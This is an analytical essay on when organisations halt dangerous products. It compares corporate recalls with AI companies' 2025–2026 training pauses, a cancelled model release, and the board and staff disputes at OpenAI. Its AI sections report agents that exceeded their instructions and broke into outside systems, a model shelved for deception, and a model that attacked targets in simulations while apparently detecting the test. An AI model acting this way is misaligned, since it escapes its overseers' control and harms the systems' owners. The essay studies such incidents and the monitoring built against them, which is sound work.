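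On the Monday, Burke went to Washington to argue for a recall of all Extra-Strength Tylenol capsules. The FBI feared that a recall would show the poisoner he could bring a large company to its knees. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) worried that it might cause more anxiety than it relieved. The next day, after an apparent copycat poisoning in California, the FDA agreed to a recall of all Tylenol capsules, 31 million bottles. Burke secured the recall in less than a week, while GM took more than nine years from its first engineering inquiry to issue its own.

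Burke had many advantages that the callers in the other cases lacked. The deaths were sudden and public, and cyanide was clearly a safety issue. The culprit was an outsider, so withdrawing the capsules did not require any colleague to admit a mistake. In a survey soon afterwards, 87 percent of Tylenol users said they realised the manufacturer was not responsible. Above all, Burke, who wanted the recall, was the chairman. Even so, he found it hard to convince managers at the subsidiary that the parent company did not care what the recall would cost.

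Johnson & Johnson estimated the cost of the recall at $100 million before tax, and its shares soon fell by about 15 percent. Burke said the decisions would have been much harder if Tylenol had been a separate company. An AI developer with one main product is closer to that hypothetical company than to Johnson & Johnson, which owned 149 other companies.

When Moore wrote, many marketing experts doubted that Tylenol could fully recover. A year later, Time's *Tylenol's Miracle Comeback* (1983) reported that public confidence had returned. People now remember the recall as good business as well as a good deed, but Burke could not count on that when he chose it. Customers could return to Tylenol because new packaging made the same product safer. A company that halts a dangerous AI model may have no comparable fix, so Tylenol's comeback does not show that callers can generally promise their colleagues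 a recovery.

### What statistics about recalls can show

Four famous cases are too few to show which kinds of company or manager act soonest, but researchers have studied this in larger samples. Wowak and colleagues (2021) examined women directors and the timing of medical recalls, and Wowak, Mannor and Wowak (2015) examined chief executives' stock options and product safety failures. Both subjects matter for AI companies, which choose their own directors and often pay staff in shares.

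An association in such data would not by itself establish a cause. A company that appoints more women as directors may also have better complaint systems or a more cautious chief executive, and a fast-growing company may both pay its executives in options and launch products hastily. Researchers can compare similar companies, or the same company before and after a change, but something else may have changed at the same time. A finding about directors would also be an average across boards, so it would be of little help in predicting whether a particular woman would vote to stop a launch.

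Recall delays are also hard to measure because they depend on when the count begins. GM took more than nine years to recall the Cobalt if the count begins with its first engineering inquiry in November 2004, but about 20 months if it begins when staff understood the connection with airbags. The delay could be as short as the five working days the law allows if the count begins with a formal determination that the defect affected safety. A company that investigates slowly can therefore look prompt if researchers have only the official dates. A study of recall times would also miss products that companies should have recalled but never did.

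Simple recall counts are also ambiguous, because more recalls could mean that a company's products have become worse or that its staff have become readier to admit faults. After the ignition switch scandal, GM issued a record number of recalls, which one U.S. senator called "a good sign" at a Senate hearing. Researchers who counted every recall as a safety failure would rate GM as most dangerous in the year when it was making its greatest effort to correct its faults.

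Ball, Shah and Donohue (2018) avoided some of these problems by using an experiment to study how managers decide on recalls. If researchers randomly give managers different versions of the same case, any reliable difference in their answers must come from what the researchers changed. But a manager reading a written case does not have to face the engineer who designed the part or the customer waiting for it. Gioia proposed a recall after seeing a burnt car and abandoned it in a meeting, so an experiment in which people answered alone would not have shown why he changed his mind.

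### The recalls that nobody investigates

Investigators start from disasters, which distorts what they find. After a seal fails, they can search the files for the memo that predicted it, but they rarely search the files of successful launches for equally worried memos. Boisjoly's warning looks unmistakable now, though his managers had also seen the shuttle fly safely several times with damaged seals.

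Engineers can warn about most dangerous products even when most of their warnings are false alarms. Suppose 10 of 1,000 products are dangerous, and an engineer warns about 9 of those 10 but also about 99 of the 990 harmless ones. An investigator who studies only the disasters finds that an engineer gave a warning in 90 percent of them, and may conclude that managers ignored the obvious. But when a manager receives one of the 108 warnings, the chance that the product is dangerous is only about 8 percent.

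Even at 8 percent, the warning can justify stopping. By the rule in the first section, stopping is worthwhile if the damage it would prevent is more than 12 times its cost. People who point out that hindsight makes the danger look more certain than it was sometimes wrongly assume that only near-certainty would have justified a stop. The Cobalt manager did not need to foresee the airbag failures to be right that a fix costing less than a dollar was worth having.

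The same bias affects how people judge successes. Johnson & Johnson believed that only a few bottles, all in the Chicago area, contained cyanide, so nearly all of the 31 million it recalled were probably harmless. If the poisoner had been caught on the first day and Tylenol had never recovered, business schools might teach the nationwide recall as an expensive overreaction, even though Burke would have made the same decision on the same evidence.

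The famous cases also leave out quiet successes. Gioia inherited about 100 active recalls, including one to replace dangerous front wheels on just 12 trucks, so Ford's process could act on a trigger when the fault fitted the expected pattern. We can't infer from the Pinto that recall departments usually ignore danger, or from Tylenol that a determined chairman usually prevails.

A fairer test would start with every warning a company received, including those that were not followed by harm. Reviewers who did not know the outcomes could read the evidence available at the time and decide whether they would have acted. An AI company could prepare for this review by recording each request to stop a model, the evidence behind it and the reason for the decision, before anyone learns whether the person who made the request was right.

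## AI companies that reached a threshold or stopped work

AI companies seldom describe the arguments behind their decisions. Outsiders learn about a stop mostly from company announcements and press reports, which give the evidence and the outcome but rarely name the person who first objected. The record is also one-sided, because companies may want credit for stopping work but have no reason to disclose that they overruled someone who called for a stop. The table lists the main episodes up to the end of November 2026.

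| Episode | What prompted it | What stopped | For how long | Who explained it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | It could not rule out a biological-weapons threshold | Nothing, but it added stricter safeguards | – | The company |
| OpenAI, 2025 | It could not rule out a "High" rating in biology | Nothing, but it added stricter safeguards | – | The company |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | Agents exceeded their instructions | Some training of its latest models | Two weeks, and until August 28 for the largest run | The company and its chief executive |
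| OpenAI's Astra, August 2026 | It could not rule out a "Critical" rating in cybersecurity | Work on Astra that fell short of new controls | Release followed on September 3 | The company and its chief executive |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | More cases of agents exceeding their instructions | Training and internal use of its most advanced models | About four weeks | The company |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Poor results on alignment tests | The release of that version | For good | The head of safety systems |
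| Anthropic, November 2026 | No incident, by its own account | The first stage of training its next model | At least six weeks | The chief executive |

### Safeguards without a halt

The first times companies decided to treat a model as having reached a threshold, they could still release it. In May 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that a model would help people make biological weapons, so it activated its ASL-3 safeguards and released the model with them in place. Its policy had already pushed it to develop the necessary filters. An evaluator with doubts was therefore asking colleagues to use filters they had built, which is much easier than asking them to stop.

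OpenAI reached the same point a little later. In June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold in biology, it announced stronger safeguards, more testing, work with outside experts and additional security controls, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It then released models that it could no longer confirm were below the threshold, with the extra protections. A new framework, adopted in April 2025, had made such releases easier to justify. OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium" risk, Fortune (2025) reported, but the new framework allowed it to release a high-risk model after taking appropriate steps to reduce the danger.

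In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model with a High rating in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the launch broke OpenAI's own safety commitments, which California law had by then made legally binding, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI says it has strengthened its cyber safeguards with every launch since. This is the only episode in which someone publicly claimed that a company had reached a threshold and failed to do what it had promised. The claim came from outside the company and after the release, when it was too late to hold the model back.

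### OpenAI's first halt

In July 2026, after its agents exceeded their instructions during tests and broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models on research jobs that could execute code or reach the internet. It soon restored a limited way to run code, then reviewed the other jobs one at a time. It also paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. OpenAI said the new security work came at "great cost" and delayed its research.

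The July halt was a response to something the agents had already done wrong, not to a capability threshold, so nobody had to interpret an ambiguous score or persuade colleagues that harm was possible. In that respect, it resembles the Tylenol recall more than a decision based on a test result.

The public learned the details on August 18, when *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. By then the two-week pause was over and smaller-scale training was under way, but OpenAI was still holding back its largest planned run until it had more evidence that its models behaved as intended. It started that run on August 28, at least four weeks after the break-in. It did so on the grounds that its new safety and security requirements were in place, and it judged for itself whether they were good enough.

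OpenAI's leaders appear to have chosen this pause. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said the company had always intended to act if capabilities outpaced safety, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left without a pause. If he is right, staff influenced the decision even if none formally called for it, because the company knew it could lose them.

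The halt also changed who can stop work at OpenAI. Automated monitors now watch the training and testing of its stronger models whenever the models can use tools. If the monitors detect a likely violation of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This is a rule-out standard with a deadline. The alarm is automated, as Blajev and Curtis wanted for unstable landings, and nobody has to win an argument before the work stops. But pausing one job for an afternoon is a much smaller sacrifice than holding back a product, so we may not be able to predict from this rule how the company would treat an alarm that required a larger sacrifice.

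OpenAI also chose to move safety and alignment research into its new, more secure systems first. So whether a pause ends a company's safety research, as Anthropic fears, depends partly on what the company pauses, at least when the pause is short.

### Astra and the Critical threshold

After a few days of tests and some expert assessments, OpenAI concluded on the evening of August 6 that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold, and it said so publicly the next day. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quoted a White House official who said OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of the delay. Once the government and the public knew, it would have been harder for anyone at OpenAI to drop the matter quietly.

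The announcement does not identify who called for the pause. Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at the company, wrote that he was "proud that we are erring on the side of caution", according to The Next Web. Altman, the chief executive, said the company needed "a little longer" to make Astra generally available safely, "but hopefully not too long", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026). The two men agreed in public, but it is unknown whether safety staff and Altman had disagreed beforehand.

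In further tests, Astra scored 100 percent on a benchmark that tests whether models can exploit known security flaws. It might have seen those flaws during training, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recent ones, and Astra again did much better than its predecessor. Experts then tested it on a well-defended browser and operating system, and it found previously unknown flaws and developed working attacks. After these tests, OpenAI declared the model Critical on September 1.

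OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3, in a week when Anthropic, Meta and Google also announced updates to their leading models, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). That was 27 days after the first announcement. The delay may have been shorter or longer than that, because OpenAI had not published a planned release date.

OpenAI decided to limit Astra's most advanced cyber functions to a few testers at first. It admitted that this would also prevent agencies and businesses from doing some legitimate work to fix their security flaws, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI regarded sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue and a main priority for its new chief revenue officer. The company was therefore holding back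 something it badly wanted to sell, and had a strong incentive to keep the restriction short.

Kobie (2026) wrote in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* that Anthropic had offered Claude Mythos only to approved organisations, and that OpenAI had withheld an early GPT model in 2019 because it considered the model too dangerous.

### Whether OpenAI followed its framework

Under the framework, OpenAI must halt further development of a Critical model, but in August it paused only the work on Astra that did not meet its new controls. Other training and testing of the model continued.

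OpenAI can defend this because on August 7 it only suspected that Astra was Critical, so the halt rule did not strictly apply yet. The rule also lets work resume once the company has specified the controls, and OpenAI began listing them in the same announcement. It has since written that it will slow or stop work when the risk is unacceptable, "as we have done before and as required per our preparedness framework". OpenAI can fairly cite Astra as a case where the framework changed its behaviour. But a caller who expected "halt" to mean stopping all work on the model would have been disappointed.

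The order in which OpenAI wrote things down is harder to defend. On August 18, it was still working on the update that it had expected to finish before it had any Critical models, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Its September 1 post declared Astra Critical, described the protections that such a model needs and concluded that Astra's were sufficient. Employees may have had an earlier internal standard to work from, but outsiders had only the general requirement that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

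One published figure shows how much that phrase leaves to judgment. On OpenAI's tests of tricks for getting round a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor. This is a large improvement, but if an attacker tried ten unrelated tricks, each with an 8.5 percent chance of success, at least one would work about 59 percent of the time. OpenAI has other defences, including classifiers and monitoring suspicious accounts, so the true risk should be lower.

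The evidence about Astra's conduct also became less clear after the release. OpenAI had run tests that tempted its models to break into surrounding systems instead of doing their assigned task. The predecessor, running without its production safeguards, tried to do so in 56 percent of the tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model yet. On September 28, however, the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in the institute's simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models, according to *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026).

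Both results can be correct because the tests were different. The model also often seemed to detect that it was in the institute's simulation, so its behaviour there may not show what it would do elsewhere. Robert Kirk, who leads the institute's work on this kind of test, still found the results concerning because the model sometimes attacked targets it had described as real. OpenAI's result of zero was therefore weaker evidence of safety than it looked, and an evaluator would have had good reason to ask for outside tests before the launch.

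The Next Web questioned whether OpenAI had acted in time, given that its containment kept failing as its models approached the Critical threshold. OpenAI later replied that, according to its retrospective tests, the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. This offers some reassurance about public use of the released model but less about OpenAI's own research, because the company had deliberately lowered its safeguards for the tests in which the break-in happened.

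OpenAI justified the release by the quality of its own protections, not by its exception for rivals, so critics could at least examine its reasoning. The framework made OpenAI act while it was still unsure, which probably took some weeks of work, but it did not hold the company to any outside standard.

### The second halt

OpenAI paused training again four weeks after it began its largest training run. *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, an Associated Press story carried by KQED, places the decision within hours of an announcement on Friday, September 25. OpenAI had disclosed that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal government websites. Transluce, an outside evaluator, reported another case that OpenAI had not confirmed.

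Reuters attributed the halt to a different immediate cause, a research model that had gained limited internet access in September (*OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, The Jakarta Post, 2026). Both causes may have contributed. The September incident is more awkward for OpenAI because it came after the company had decided that its new requirements made the largest run safe enough to start.

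OpenAI promised to resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". Nobody could have tested that condition in advance, because it did not specify the safeguards or how to measure them. On October 23, about four weeks after the halt began, the company announced that it had resumed. According to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, the company had tightened its security controls and barred internet access during the training of frontier models. The ban is much more useful than the original promise to someone who later has to invoke it, because an engineer can check whether a training job can reach the internet and, if it can, report a specific breach.

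This was the broadest of OpenAI's stops, since it covered internal use of the most advanced models as well as their training. Leaders again seem to have made the decision, this time under pressure from lawmakers and outside experts. OpenAI also said it expected to "hit pause" again as other problems emerged. If staff come to see pauses as normal, the next person may find it easier to ask for one, as the water-company crews did.

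### A version that never came out

On September 28, three days after the disclosure about government websites, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The *Wall Street Journal* had reported the cancellation earlier that day, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and was too willing to go beyond its assigned task without asking for directions.

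Neither fault corresponds to one of the framework's capability thresholds, but OpenAI treats alignment as part of the protection that a Critical cyber model needs. It had also introduced an alignment test that Astra had to pass before wider use inside the company. Jain said the decision involved a trade-off between keeping a model within the scope of its task and avoiding "laziness" when it meets difficulties. A colleague who wanted to launch could therefore have argued in good faith that customers value a persistent model.

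This episode comes closest of all these to a subordinate stopping colleagues who wanted to go ahead. The head of safety systems, rather than the chief executive, explained the reasons, which came from safety tests. People at OpenAI had been preparing an October release, and the company was about to hold its annual developer conference. Jackson thought losing the model just before the event would hurt, and noted that some users were promising to switch to Anthropic.

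However, there is no public account of a dispute, and OpenAI's leaders may have agreed as soon as they saw the results. They had just halted training because agents were exceeding their instructions, so releasing a model with more of the same tendency would have been very hard to explain. Jain, or whoever first objected, therefore had unusually favourable conditions. The decision shows that safety results can stop a scheduled launch in such conditions. It is weaker evidence of what would happen if there had been no recent incident and the model had scored only slightly worse than its predecessor.

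Jackson expected some people to dismiss the announcement as a way to attract interest from investors and the public. He doubted that this was the motive, partly because investors seemed to be reacting badly to talk of safety problems. The cancellation applied to only one version and delayed OpenAI by perhaps a couple of months. The company said it would keep using the same base model for future versions of GPT-6 while it worked on the faults, and by early December a GPT-6.2 Astra was publicly available. Jackson also pointed out that GPT-6 Astra, which had troubled the AI Security Institute, was already on the market.

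### Anthropic's delay

In mid-August, while OpenAI was slowing down, Anthropic said it did not need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. On November 30, it announced a delay. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company had postponed pretraining, the initial stage of training, from November to January. The delay would last at least six weeks, and longer if Anthropic was not satisfied with its progress on safety by then.

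Amodei, who announced the delay, wrote that Anthropic had recently decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time. The company wanted to improve the model's alignment and make its weights harder to steal. He said that no incident had prompted the delay, nor had any credible concern that one had occurred.

No predefined trigger prompted this stop. Amodei did not say that a model had crossed a threshold, and an employee who had wanted the same delay in October would have had no rule to invoke. There is also no sign that a subordinate forced the decision on him. Amodei still considered it infeasible and undesirable to stop AI development altogether, and argued for slowing down enough to handle a dangerous period safely. His position was like that of James Burke at Johnson & Johnson, since he both favoured the delay and had the power to order it.

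He was under outside pressure, though, and a company that chooses to stop can still be responding to people who have no formal power over it. METR had recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. More than 100 protesters had gathered outside the company's headquarters on the day its shares began trading, and a coalition of critics had declared that it was not a safe AI lab, according to Nolan.

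### Whether the delay cost anything

Amodei called six weeks very substantial, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month gap, but a company that pauses loses that much ground only if its rival keeps working. OpenAI's two general halts in 2026 lasted about two and four weeks, also six in total. The companies stopped different kinds of training, so the comparison is rough, but Anthropic may have lost little ground to its closest competitor.

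Some readers doubted that Anthropic had given up anything. StanislavKrym (2026) posted the announcement on LessWrong, an online forum where people often discuss AI risk, under the title *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. A commenter, Archimedes, asked whether it might be "safety-washing", since Anthropic could have just finished pretraining one group of models and be about to use its computing power for the later stages of their training anyway. The "delay" would then be a normal gap between two models.

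Another commenter, Jacob Young, replied that someone would blow the whistle if Anthropic was using such a public statement as cover for racing ahead. This argument is weakened by evidence that many employees who know about misconduct don't report it. A commenter called Afterimage argued more convincingly that a fake pause would risk Anthropic's reputation for a very small gain. This makes an outright lie unlikely, but the company could still have delayed something when delaying required little sacrifice.

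The staff transfers are stronger evidence of sacrifice. Anthropic had moved dozens of technical employees, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, to work indefinitely on alignment, security and safeguards. It was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. Those people cannot build the next model while they are doing safety work, regardless of how the company uses its computers. Anthropic also said it would try a 14-day wait before using a significantly more powerful model to help develop the next one, although Amodei's proposal for the industry was 60 to 90 days.

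An evaluator could largely settle the question by checking Anthropic's training schedule from before the decision, to see whether the data and design would have been ready in November, and a log of how the company used its chips during the six weeks. Anthropic gave up a lot by waiting if the data and design were ready and it left the reserved computing power idle or used it for safety research, but much less if the design was unfinished and the chips were being used to improve products.

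### The rise in Anthropic's shares

On the day of the announcement, Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent to close at $106.45. Employees who own shares would certainly notice the rise, but one day's price change after one announcement is only weak evidence against the fear that investors punish caution.

Rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption, and the company published research on cryptography that Monday. Investors may have bought the shares because they thought its models were more powerful than they had realised. Amodei also proposed laws in his essay that would slow the whole industry, which could protect a company already among the leaders. The shares had traded for less than two weeks, so it was hard to judge how large a move was normal.

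The timing within the day is not much help in identifying the cause either. Nolan reported a rise of about 7 percent when the market opened, after the essay had appeared, so more than half of the day's gain came later. Investors may have taken several hours to appreciate the delay, or they may have been reacting to something else.

Even if the delay itself pleased investors, it was a mild stop. Anthropic withdrew no product, kept selling its existing models, and told the market roughly when work would resume. A caller could reasonably mention the share price to colleagues who insist that any delay would be a financial disaster, but she could not use it to promise that investors would welcome an indefinite halt or the cancellation of a model that customers were waiting for.

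## AI directors and staff who acted against their colleagues

The leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic appear to have agreed with every stop in the previous section, so those episodes are little evidence of what happens when leaders object. In November 2023, OpenAI's directors used their greatest power and fired their chief executive, but within five days he was back and most of them were gone. Most of the other insiders who have openly opposed these companies were employees, who could object, resign or go public but could not order a stop.

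### The removal of Sam Altman

A nonprofit board controlled OpenAI in 2023. Its directors had a duty to see that advanced AI benefited humanity, and no duty to make money for investors. The six directors were Altman, the company's president Greg Brockman, its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three people from outside the company: Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no seat on the board.

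On Friday, November 17, Sutskever and the three outside directors dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chairman. Brockman resigned from the company the same day. The board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" and had hindered its work, but it gave no example. Microsoft learned of the decision only minutes before the public did. On Saturday, OpenAI's chief operating officer told staff that the decision had nothing to do with malfeasance or the company's safety practices.

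Investors and executives spent the weekend pressing the directors to take Altman back. The directors refused and on Sunday night appointed Emmett Shear, a founder of the video site Twitch, as interim chief executive. Hours later, Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead its new AI research group.

On Monday, OpenAI employees published a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the whole board resigned and reinstated Altman. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them of jobs for everyone at OpenAI. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, including Sutskever, who said he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal. Many signatories had money at stake. Investors had been about to buy shares from employees at a valuation of about $86 billion, and the dismissal put that sale in doubt.

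Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, and D'Angelo stayed on with two new directors. Microsoft later received a non-voting observer seat.

### What the board could not do

When OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, nobody had invoked a capability threshold, and the company did not publish its first safety framework until the following month. The law firm WilmerHale, investigating for the new board, concluded that the directors had acted because they no longer trusted Altman, not over product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI published only a summary of the firm's findings. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later said that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If she is right, the dispute indirectly concerned safety, since directors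 cannot enforce a commitment if they are misinformed about whether the company is keeping it.

WilmerHale found that OpenAI's directors had acted within their broad discretion when they fired Sam Altman. But they could not make anyone keep working for them, and if nine in ten employees had left for Microsoft, the directors would have controlled a company with few people left to run it. Microsoft could bring this about without a vote on the board, by offering the staff jobs.

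That offer also made signing less risky. An employee who defies her directors alone may lose her job, but the directors could hardly punish 700 people, and anyone they did punish had a job waiting. Objectors in the volunteer's dilemma are safer when they act together, and here that safety helped employees oppose the directors who were trying to exercise oversight. By the end, the few dozen employees who had not signed stood out, so some signatures may reflect pressure from colleagues more than support for Altman.

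The directors also lost their allies inside the company. In 2025, Sutskever testified in a lawsuit that he had written a long memo for the outside directors accusing Altman of a pattern of lying, and that much of his evidence came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. After the board fired Altman, both signed the letter demanding his return. In Asch's experiments, participants conformed more when an ally joined the majority than when the ally left.

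A board may still be able to halt a model. Dismissing a popular chief executive is a much larger step than delaying a launch by six weeks, and OpenAI's staff had no evidence they could examine. A board that published an alarming test result and asked for a limited pause might keep most of its employees. But a halt could also threaten a share sale, and a partner could offer to hire the staff and finish the model elsewhere.

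Toner and McCauley wrote in *The Economist* in May 2024 that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". Critics of the board instead blame its silence about its reasons. That silence surely hurt, because it left employees to judge the decision by its effect on their company and shares. But a good explanation would not have removed Microsoft's offer or the money at stake, and no AI company's board has yet tested whether an explanation would be enough.

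### OpenAI's departures in 2024

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a Superalignment team under Sutskever and Jan Leike to find ways of controlling AI much smarter than people. It promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then, spread over four years. In May 2024 both men resigned. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Altman agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do. The company then broke up the team and moved its members to other groups.

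That promise would have been hard to invoke because, with most of the four years still to run, OpenAI could say the computing power would come later. If OpenAI had promised a stated amount each quarter, Leike could have reported a breach within months.

OpenAI also asked employees who left at that time to sign a contract that forbade them from ever criticising the company. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused and put nearly $2 million at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). After the news site Vox published the terms, Altman apologised and OpenAI released former employees from them.

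Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares and that he had not known about the provision allowing this. Vox then published company documents that contained such a provision and carried his signature. The threat could silence employees even if OpenAI never carried it out, because an employee who believed it would have stayed quiet, and nobody would have had a reason to record the case.

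In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns" and that whistleblower laws did not help, because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked companies to stop forbidding criticism, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with directors, regulators and independent experts, to support open criticism, and not to retaliate against people who went public after other routes had failed.

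Only four of the 13 people who signed the 2024 letter still worked at OpenAI, and all four withheld their names. Seven months earlier, more than 700 OpenAI employees had signed the letter supporting Altman. The comparison is rough, because the organisers probably showed the 2024 letter to far fewer people and many employees may have disagreed with it. But the 2024 signatories were also criticising their employer without the kind of powerful partner that had backed employees in 2023, when they were trying to save the company.

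### Two resignations in 2026

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. His posts reached 100 million people, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). In *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, Mills (2026) quotes his explanation: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners."

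Coxon objected mainly to the race between companies, which no safety framework forbids. An employee with the same objection has no crossed threshold or missed safeguard to report. Resigning may then be the clearest way to object, and giving up shares makes the objection more credible because that choice is hard to explain as self-interest.

*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. His public agreement with a departing critic counts against the idea that Anthropic punishes all dissent, but it also shows that staff can agree about a danger without anyone stopping work. According to Nolan, Amodei answers such criticism by saying that a careful company at the frontier can raise standards for the whole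 industry.

David Robinson left OpenAI a few weeks later, after three and a half years. He had written the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He explained his decision in *The Atlantic*, and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) gives extracts. OpenAI releases a model, looks for problems and then improves its protections. Robinson said this approach "guarantees periodic failures" that grow larger as models become more capable. He wanted AI companies to work like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection, so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. He had never met a colleague with experience running such systems.

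Robinson argued that the debate had to go beyond "specific rules or new laws" to the culture inside the companies. Evidence from aviation partly supports this. Pilots have a precise go-around rule and still land after nearly all unstable approaches, so a rule can achieve little where people routinely ignore it. But aviation is also one of the industries Robinson holds up as a model, which suggests that people in a strong safety culture can still come to tolerate a particular breach. A rule also gives an employee something specific to cite to her superiors, who can dismiss a complaint about careless culture as her opinion.

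Explaining why he left, Robinson wrote that he and his colleagues "were so busy sprinting" that they seldom had time to consider big changes, though he wondered whether he should have stayed and fought. Most research on silence at work is about fear and futility, whereas Robinson describes people who may have been willing to object but always had another launch to prepare for. He concluded that stronger incentives for safety must come partly from outside the company.

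OpenAI replied that it was improving security, monitoring and its work with outside evaluators, and that it pauses training or holds back models when necessary. By then it had halted training and cancelled a release. Those decisions contradict the claim that it never slows down, but they came after its agents had broken into other organisations' systems. This fits the pattern of failure and repair that Robinson described.

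### Warnings and dismissals at OpenAI

Two OpenAI employees reportedly made something close to a safety call months before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, when they told executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that testing needed to be quick to keep the releases on schedule. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a letter to Altman from 20 House Democrats for this account, and they relied on *The New York Times*. The lawmakers added that OpenAI had not mentioned the warnings when it answered an earlier letter.

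If the report is accurate, the employees identified a specific gap and raised it with people who could close it, but were overruled to keep the launch on schedule. They also seem to have been right about what was missing. OpenAI said in October that when it replayed the records of the break-in, its new monitors raised an alarm more than 30 hours before the breach. This suggests that there were warning signs to find, but it doesn't prove that the monitoring the employees wanted would have worked in July, because engineers who already know about an attack can build a monitor to catch it.

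On October 1, OpenAI announced that it had parted ways with three people for mishandling sensitive information. They were Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, who had worked on its investigation of the break-in, and Jasmine Wang, a program manager on the safety team. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to audit the incident. The table shows what both sides accept and what they dispute.

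| Undisputed | What OpenAI says | What the researchers say |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI dismissed all three | It found a pattern of misconduct and a "significant breach of trust" | They gave no confidential information to outsiders |
| Korbak dealt with METR for OpenAI | It has not linked the dismissals to METR | A manager told Korbak that the reason was how he communicated with METR |
| Wang had access to an executive's email | The three broke its rules on handling information | OpenAI gave her the access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked |
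| All three worked on safety | It did not dismiss them for raising concerns | The dismissals frighten others who might |

Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, noted that OpenAI had not disclosed its specific reasons for the firings. Korbak said the company gave him its reasons only orally. According to Constantin, OpenAI reportedly acted after checking the researchers' personal phones and finding that they had set messages to disappear in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the nonprofit Redwood Research. That setting is consistent with either hiding a leak or ordinary caution, and it deletes the messages that could have shown which it was.

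OpenAI needs strict rules because it can't protect the secrets of a dangerous model if each employee decides alone what to tell outsiders. Someone who raises safety concerns can also break those rules. But the rules are easy to apply selectively, because almost everyone who works with outside evaluators shares sensitive material. The best test of OpenAI's explanation would be to compare how it treated the three with how it treated colleagues who handled information in the same way but had raised no concerns. If OpenAI had given those colleagues only a warning, its explanation would look much weaker.

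OpenAI has faced similar accusations. In April 2024 it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a Superalignment researcher, over an alleged leak. He said that he had removed the sensitive parts of a document before showing it to outside researchers, and that OpenAI had really dismissed him for sending directors a memo criticising the company's security. OpenAI denied that his concerns led to his dismissal. In January 2026 it dismissed a safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch. Sayidali and colleagues report that the company accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders cannot tell which of these dismissals, if any, were retaliation.

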